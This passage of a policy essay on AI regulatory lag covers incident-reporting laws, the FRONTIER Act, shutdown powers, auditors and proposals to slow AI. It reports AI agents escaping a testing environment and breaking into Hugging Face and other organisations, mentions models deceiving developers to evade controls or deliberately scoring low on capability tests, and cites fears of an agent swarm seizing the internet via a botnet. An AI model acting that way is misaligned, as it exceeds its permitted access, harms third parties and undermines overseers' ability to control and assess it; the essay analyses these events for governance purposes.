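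The table also understates how long a breach can go unnoticed, because Hugging Face announced this one quickly. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The public learned about the earliest of these breaches at least three months after it happened, and officials who relied on public information could not have responded to it sooner.

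Some laws were in force in July, but they were poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53 had applied for six months, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the breach to California. The EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied to the most powerful models since August 2025, but it too applies only when there is serious harm, and it is doubtful that it covers unreleased models. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines only on 2 August, 20 days after the breach ended.

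Federal law already made it a crime to break into a computer. Trump's order of 2 June told the Attorney General to prioritise such cases against people who use AI, including those who use agents to get data unlawfully. But the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer intentionally, so a prosecutor would have trouble applying it if nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew that they would. The problem is more that the law was written for human hackers than that officials failed to enforce it.

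Congress responded quickly to the news, but mostly with ideas it already had. In the FRONTIER Act press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". But Trahan, a Democrat, and her Republican co-author Jay Obernolte had already released a discussion draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The breach gave them a good argument for a bill they had already begun writing. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and haste may help explain why its definitions might not cover the breach that prompted it.

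The FRONTIER Act does better on this point because it would count a loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is injured. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

### The bills before Congress

In his office's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Jay Obernolte said he wanted to ensure that "our regulatory framework keeps pace" without undermining innovation. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and have auditors check every year that they follow it. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain an independent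 verification organisation that could access unredacted records at any time.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce quickly suspend an AI model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and could come without notice in an emergency, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

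These powers resemble those the government used on Anthropic in June, but the bill would give the company more protection. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, so a single provisional order could have covered them. If the danger had met the bill's high threshold, Commerce could have acted just as fast but would have had to explain its decision. The bill would also forbid federal officials to use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although a future administration could try to get around this by giving a different reason.

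The rest of the bill would probably work more slowly than planned. It gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the verification organisations, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The new official would also have to hire a staff during those 180 days. OSHA's workplace standards took 55 months on average even when Congress or a court set a deadline.

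The largest disagreement is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its drafters aimed this clause at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, defended a national approach at a panel that Keith covered. He pointed out that some state laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

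Uniform rules are easier to follow, but they make regulatory lag depend on Congress alone. If the federal definition of an incident proved too narrow, California could not fix it for its own residents, and everyone would have to wait for Congress to amend the law. In November Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. Her new version would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

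Another bill, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many more, but AP reported on 4 December that legislators still had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

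Congress moved faster on data centres than on frontier AI. Senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would change how the government issues construction permits and protect households from higher electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Voters notice what they pay for electricity, and the legislation offers something to both builders and their neighbours. A law on frontier AI would have fewer immediately visible benefits, even if it prevented a disaster.

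In November, House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to ask their contacts in industry and intelligence what happened and advise Congress. This could help legislators understand an incident sooner, but a caucus cannot force a company to answer.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, including 56 of 100 Senate seats. That leaves them short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House committee on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

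Bills that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. If Congress then passed it within a year and the Under Secretary met every deadline, the main rules would be ready in mid-2028, five and a half years after ChatGPT's release and almost two years after the Hugging Face breach.

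## Can regulation be made faster or less dependent on speed?

A quicker vote on the FRONTIER Act would shorten only one stage of regulatory lag. Officials would still have to notice new dangers and revise the rules as models changed. Reformers have proposed remedies for each of these stages, and many have already been tried in other industries.

### Noticing sooner

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a reporting system meant to spread such warnings, and pilots, controllers and mechanics now send it about 100,000 confidential reports a year. NASA removes the names before it shares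 a report. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty.

Fatal airline crashes have since become very rare in the United States. Aircraft and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the decline is due to reporting, but a warning might well have saved the TWA flight.

Incident reports could give AI regulators the same kind of warning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, but they have to disclose them and report incidents, so legislators can base later rules on experience.

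This works only if the law requires the right reports. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, largely because their definitions of an incident require serious harm. The EU's legislators wrote their definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In November 2026 a report by a California state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The wider reporting matters more than the shorter deadline, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

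Companies may fear that reports will reveal trade secrets or help people sue them. SB 53 deals with part of this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, as the California Legislature's summary of the bill explains. Regulators could also copy aviation and go easy on companies that promptly report honest mistakes. (Pilots get no such protection for deliberate violations.)

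An independent evaluator embedded in an AI company could notice problems that the company doesn't report. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its employees have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They can enter without notice, and they normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

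Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not realised what they meant. The commission's inspector general also found that the commission had let the plant's owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, partly to spare the owner the cost. AI evaluators therefore need expertise and independence as well as access. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

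### Deciding sooner

Soft law can come into use quickly because it doesn't need a legislature's agreement. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant recalls people insisting in about 2006 that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. His best example of successful soft law is stem cell research, where leading journals publish work only from scientists who show they have followed agreed standards.

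Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Marchant concludes that soft law needs indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. For example, an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, and a court can hold the company liable for the resulting harm.

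The stem cell example also shows where soft law fails. Journals have leverage over scientists, who need to publish, but not over the hundreds of "rogue" clinics that the FDA struggled to control, which only need patients. Marchant concedes that AI companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. His reply to supporters of hard law, that waiting for legislators would be irresponsible, justifies starting with soft law but not relying on it alone.

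Legislators can also save time by leaving some decisions to an agency. Since 1984 the US Drug Enforcement Administration has been able to ban a new drug temporarily without the full procedure. In November 2010 it announced that it would ban the synthetic cannabis compound JWH-018 and four similar ones, and it did so in March 2011. Congress did not ban them permanently until 2012. Sellers moved on to other compounds, but delegating the power did make the decision faster.

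Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that agencies should define "frontier model" because they can update a definition faster than a legislature can. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the frontier. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure excludes research and failed experiments, but the bill's threshold would probably still have missed R1, and the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change it.

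A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, a state department recommends changes to the definition each year, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

Legislators had some reason to keep control, since an agency that decides whom a law covers has a lot of power and voters can't remove its staff. The US Supreme Court has also become less willing to allow broad delegation. Winter and Bullock reply that legislators can limit the agency's authority and supervise its use. Permission to update one number should be much easier to defend than permission to regulate AI in general.

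### Thresholds that trigger duties

Some rules take effect automatically when something measurable happens. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, for instance, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide that the market was in trouble.

A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early twice that week, partly because traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. The government suspended the rule after four days.

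Winter and Bullock recommend similar if-then rules for AI. The easiest trigger to measure is the computing power used for training, but a fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. A government that wants to cover every model at least as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model will need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in three years (10²⁶/27). To cover only the frontier, the government would instead have to raise the threshold if computing power for the largest training runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, since it will be about 90 times as high in three years. Without these updates, the threshold will miss some dangerous models and include others that are far behind the frontier.

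A capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, is closer to what regulators care about than a threshold based on computing power or spending. The June 2026 executive order uses a test like this. But testers may miss an ability, and a developer may train a model to do badly on the test. Regulators can partly address these problems by using computing power or spending to decide which companies have to allow independent tests, and the results to decide what else those companies have to do.

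### Preparing before the danger is clear

Even a well-chosen trigger is of little use to a regulator that has no experts to respond. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate AI later. They call this radical optionality, and they base it on four assumptions:

1. AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
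2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage the risks.
3. Governments will have to oversee it in some way, because it will have military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do this takes years.

Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights and much more hiring. Most of this costs companies little. For example, the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they consider even Britain's funding far too little.

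Funders have paid before for work that might never be used. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, Britain's public funder of health research had scientists design several studies for the next flu pandemic and then suspend them. The scientists adapted and restarted some of them for Covid-19 in early 2020, which saved time even though the studies had been designed for flu.

In the earlier example of a technology with even odds of being harmful, waiting a year for evidence had an expected cost of 30 units if the government could act at once, but 50 if it needed another two years. Being ready was therefore worth 20 units, half the cost of the rule. Winter and Bullock go much further and put almost no limit on how much money and political effort governments should put into preparing. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the effort and money many times over. But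 that argument would support almost any proposal about AI, so it can't help a government choose between them. The same resources could also go to other safety measures.

Critics worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock reply that collecting information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply, because a determined government can often turn a limited power into a much more forceful one. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such rules would cover.)

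Leaving out emergency powers is also risky, because officials without them will improvise, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. The California report recommends letting the state order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. A company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. A power with published conditions like these seems safer than an improvised one, but California's legislature would first have to grant it.

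### Revising sooner

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law Congress passed in 2001 to expand government surveillance after the September 11 attacks, had such a clause. The government later used the section to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Edward Snowden had revealed this by the time the section came up for renewal in 2015. It expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. Without the deadline, Congress could much more easily have left the law unchanged.

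But a law that is still needed can easily expire, because its renewal has to get past the same veto points as a new bill. Section 215 lapsed in 2020, when Congress and the president couldn't agree on a renewal. Sunset clauses are therefore better for restrictions that may turn out to be unnecessary than for basic safety duties. A legislature can instead require a review of those duties by a set date and keep them in force until it decides to change them.

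In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a product on real customers under supervision, sometimes without applying all the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after joining. This shows that sandboxes help firms, but not that they lead regulators to write better rules.

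In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and then the AI works alone. These checks give the state evidence before AI renewals become widespread, but 250 is a small sample. Even if doctors find no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent (3/250, a common rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence), or 12,000 serious errors per million renewals. Utah could reduce the risk by continuing to check a random sample.

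### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has a more precise tool for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before it significantly changes a device, and the review can take months. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in 2020 for software that guides nurses through heart ultrasounds.

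One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Suppose the first version catches 90 percent of these episodes, and 40 percent of its alarms are false. The plan has three parts, which could look like this:

1. The maker describes the changes it wants to make. It will retrain the software on data from more patients to reduce false alarms.
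2. It explains how it will test them. Each new version has to catch at least 90 percent of episodes among patients whose data the maker didn't use for training, and work about equally well for men and women and for different ages. The maker also says how it will inform hospitals and how it will restore the old version if something goes wrong.
3. It assesses the risks. A version with fewer false alarms might miss a rare condition, for instance, so the maker explains how its tests would detect this.

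A year later, the maker has a version that catches 91 percent of episodes, with 25 percent false alarms. It can release this version at once and keep the test results for FDA inspectors. If the new version caught only 88 percent, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. If the software also learned to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new application to offer this feature, however well it worked, because doctors would use the software for a different purpose.

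For updates within the plan, the delay falls from months to the time the tests take. There is little evidence yet on whether this helps patients. The FDA relies on companies to test their own products, which is a concern, but it approves the tests and the pass mark beforehand, so a company can't switch to an easier test after seeing the results.

Change control plans are harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single purpose and may gain abilities that its developer didn't plan. A regulator could still approve a range of updates in advance, such as cheaper or faster versions of a model that score no higher than the original on tests of hacking and biological weapons knowledge. At present, an American company needs no federal permission to release a frontier model, so there is no approval process to speed up. If the government introduced licences, it could use change control plans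 to answer the objection that every small update would have to wait for approval.

### Private verifiers

Governments can also leave much of the technical work to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every AI developer must hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

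The legal profession in England and Wales works somewhat like this. A public board oversees several regulators, each responsible for a branch of the profession. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. The board commissioned a review, which found that the solicitors' regulator had not acted adequately. The board held the regulator to account, but only after the clients' money had gone missing.

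In September 2026 California passed two laws that create part of such a market. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors can't check their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 lets the state grant some auditors the higher status of independent verification organisation. The governor then moved some deadlines up by about a year, so the state must publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

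Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. The main incentive to hire one is that a company sued over harm from its model can point to its audit. Under SB 813, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company might therefore look for a lenient auditor just to strengthen its defence in court.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

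The November report suggests a similar system for California, in which independent verification would be compulsory, verifiers would be licensed and the state might assign them to companies. Hadfield was one of the report's advisers, although her original plan let developers choose their own regulator. The Gujarat result is a good reason to drop that part of her plan. Verifiers could still compete on their methods, but the state would decide who gets the work.

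### An AI version of FINRA?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI body would test models for abilities such as hacking, deception and helping to make biological weapons. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent.

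The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a public agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

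A private body could hire experts more easily than the government because it could pay them more. It could also make rules quickly. The SEC normally has to approve or reject a proposed FINRA rule within about eight months of publishing it, although FINRA often works on a rule for much longer before that. But Congress would have to act before an AI body could have these powers. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) explains that even a purely industry-run body would need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of running a cartel.

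FINRA's record doesn't show whether a private or a public regulator is better. FINRA missed several chances to expose Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud, but SEC staff had suspected him since 1997 and also failed to stop him. The number of firms funding the regulator matters more. FINRA's budget doesn't depend much on any single broker, whereas five or six companies would pay for most of the AI body and supply much of its expertise. A compulsory fee would prevent them from threatening to withdraw their money, and a rule against staff moving directly between the body and a company would also help limit their influence.

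The US Constitution may also limit what a private body can do. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks the government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced models. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has reviewed the decision. So a private AI body could test models and recommend action, but a public official would probably have to order a shutdown. The government would therefore need some experts of its own, as Winter and Bullock also say of Hadfield and Clark's plan.

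### Regulators that use AI

AI might speed up regulation as well as research. In 2025 Britain's government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool identified the main themes and sorted the responses, and its results closely matched those of officials. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant that summarises reports of side effects and helps staff review applications. That September the agency said it was also using AI to look for misleading drug advertisements.

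The US Department of Transportation wants to use Google's Gemini to write first drafts of rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's top lawyer told staff they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough".

These tools will save some time, but drafting rules and reading comments are only part of the work. Suppose a rule takes 48 months, and staff spend 12 of them on those two tasks. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, the rule still takes about 37 months, because staff spend the other 36 collecting evidence, negotiating with other officials and waiting for reviews.

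Errors could cancel out the time AI saves. FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies. If an invented study gets into the justification for a rule, a court may strike the rule down, forcing the agency to start again. Staff can check every citation, but that takes time. Opponents of a rule can also use AI to produce comments faster than an agency can read them. Even before such tools were common, about 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 rule about internet providers were fake, according to New York's attorney general.

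An agency may also come to depend on a company it regulates. When Anthropic turned off its two newest models for all customers in June 2026, an agency that relied on them would have lost them without warning. Agencies can reduce this risk by keeping a second model available and making sure staff can still do the work themselves. The benefits of using AI already seem to outweigh the risks for routine sorting, where people can check a sample, but the case for letting AI draft safety rules is much weaker.

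### Rules that need not keep up

Some rules work for decades without updates. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to keep workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The details are in codes of practice, which officials can change without a new act. An employer may ignore a code, but after an accident it has to prove that it protected its workers in some other way. The Act is still in force, and deaths at work have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1974, partly because fewer people now work in dangerous industries.

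Liability for outcomes can adapt in a similar way. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. No law required radios, and few tugs had them, but a federal appeals court held the owners responsible in 1932 because radios were cheap and would have prevented the loss. The court extended the old duty to take care to a new technology without new legislation. California's attorney general is now suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports, so a court may soon decide how far existing law covers such attacks.

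A court case can take years, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help cover such losses. Each American nuclear plant must have $500 million of private insurance, and plant operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to about $16 billion in total. Insurers would have trouble pricing AI risks because they have few past accidents to learn from, but incident reports would gradually give them data. Money can't repair some kinds of harm, so governments also need some rules that apply before an accident.

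Legislators can separate the parts of those rules that will last from the parts that have to follow the technology.

| Put in the statute | Leave to an agency to update |
|---|---|
| Developers must report serious incidents and near misses | Which kinds of near miss count |
| They must let independent verifiers test their models | Which tests to use and what result is too dangerous |
| They must be able to shut their systems down | How to show that the shutdown works |
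| The most advanced developers have extra duties | The computing or spending threshold |
| They must pay for the harm they cause | How much insurance they need |

The duties in the left column can stay the same as models improve, while those in the right column may need changes every year, and some may need them sooner. If the agency falls behind, the duties on the left stay in force, but the tests may no longer detect the most dangerous abilities. Congress can pass the left column without predicting the next five years of AI, but it has to fund an agency that can keep the right column up to date.

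## Can the technology be slowed to a pace regulators can follow?

Even a regulator with good staff and up-to-date powers could need a year or two to understand a new danger, so some people want to slow AI down as well as speed up regulation. Faster rules shorten the regulatory lag (L), and slower development lengthens the time before serious harm becomes irreversible (T).

### Four ways to slow AI

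People use "slowing" for at least four different policies:

- **A company pause.** One developer stops some of its work for a while, usually to fix a problem.
- **A speed limit.** Developers may continue, but capability may grow only so much in a given period, or only if safeguards improve too.
- **A ban.** A law forbids a class of system, such as AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, however slowly anyone builds it.
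- **Differential development.** Governments or companies delay dangerous technologies and advance protective ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002.

Suppose the time horizon has to double n more times before AI can do irreversible harm, each doubling takes D months, and developers pause for P months. Then

T = n × D + P

A pause adds a fixed number of months to the time left, while a speed limit multiplies that time by raising D. The table uses an assumed D of four months.

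| Policy | T if the danger is one doubling away | T if it is four doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 4 months | 16 months |
| Six-week pause | 5.4 months | 17.4 months |
| One-year pause | 16 months | 28 months |
| Speed limit that halves the growth rate | 8 months | 32 months |

A long pause helps more than a speed limit if the danger is close, and less if it is further off. Differential development raises the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, because a model has to be more capable to break into software that defenders have already repaired. A ban that worked would keep AI from ever reaching that level. But nobody knows how far off that level is, and a pause by one company delays the danger only if no other company reaches it first.

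### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Their main argument was that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026).

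The letter calls for the ability to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two of the workers' employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company gives up little by asking for this option, but the request is still useful because tools for checking compliance with an agreement could take years to build.

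By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this. His plan has three steps:

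1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not prevent an unreleased model from carrying out another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

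On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed up with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general rule to keep capability in step with safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones, and that the government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

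Burtsev's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the wait would slow progress. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, the extra progress from AI research takes at least ten months to double. A 60-day wait would raise this to about fourteen months, and a 90-day wait to about fifteen. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's own trial would raise it only to eleven. These figures assume that the full wait is added to the cycle, but a company could keep using its older models to develop the next generation during the wait.

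Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so a regulator that judges models one by one may just end up endorsing unsafe companies. This objection applies to any rule that depends on testing, but it applies less to a fixed waiting period.

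Others distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that the leading company gains most if everyone keeps their place. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the November essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did none of what the essay asks. Amodei thinks nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Both critics' points are reasons for legislators to set the pace, as the essay also recommends. Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's writing.

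### How would anyone measure the speed?

A speed limit needs a speedometer. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. They want to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

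perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words (strictly, pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

Perplexity is easy to measure and its scores don't quickly hit a ceiling, but it has serious weaknesses as a legal standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Those gains account for much of the recent progress. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, but outsiders can't check them because they come from the company's internal code. A regulator would need to run the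 test itself on a secret text and combine it with tests of particular abilities, such as hacking.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for preparing to slow AI research. It argues that AI may automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

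The paper first estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ pieces of words a day, and a model produces about 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher a day. That makes OpenAI's capacity equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this computing power for research instead of serving customers.

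The paper then asks whether such a workforce could keep speeding up. It uses the Jones model and assumes that, after full automation, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Growth then accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes

(1/2)^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 76%

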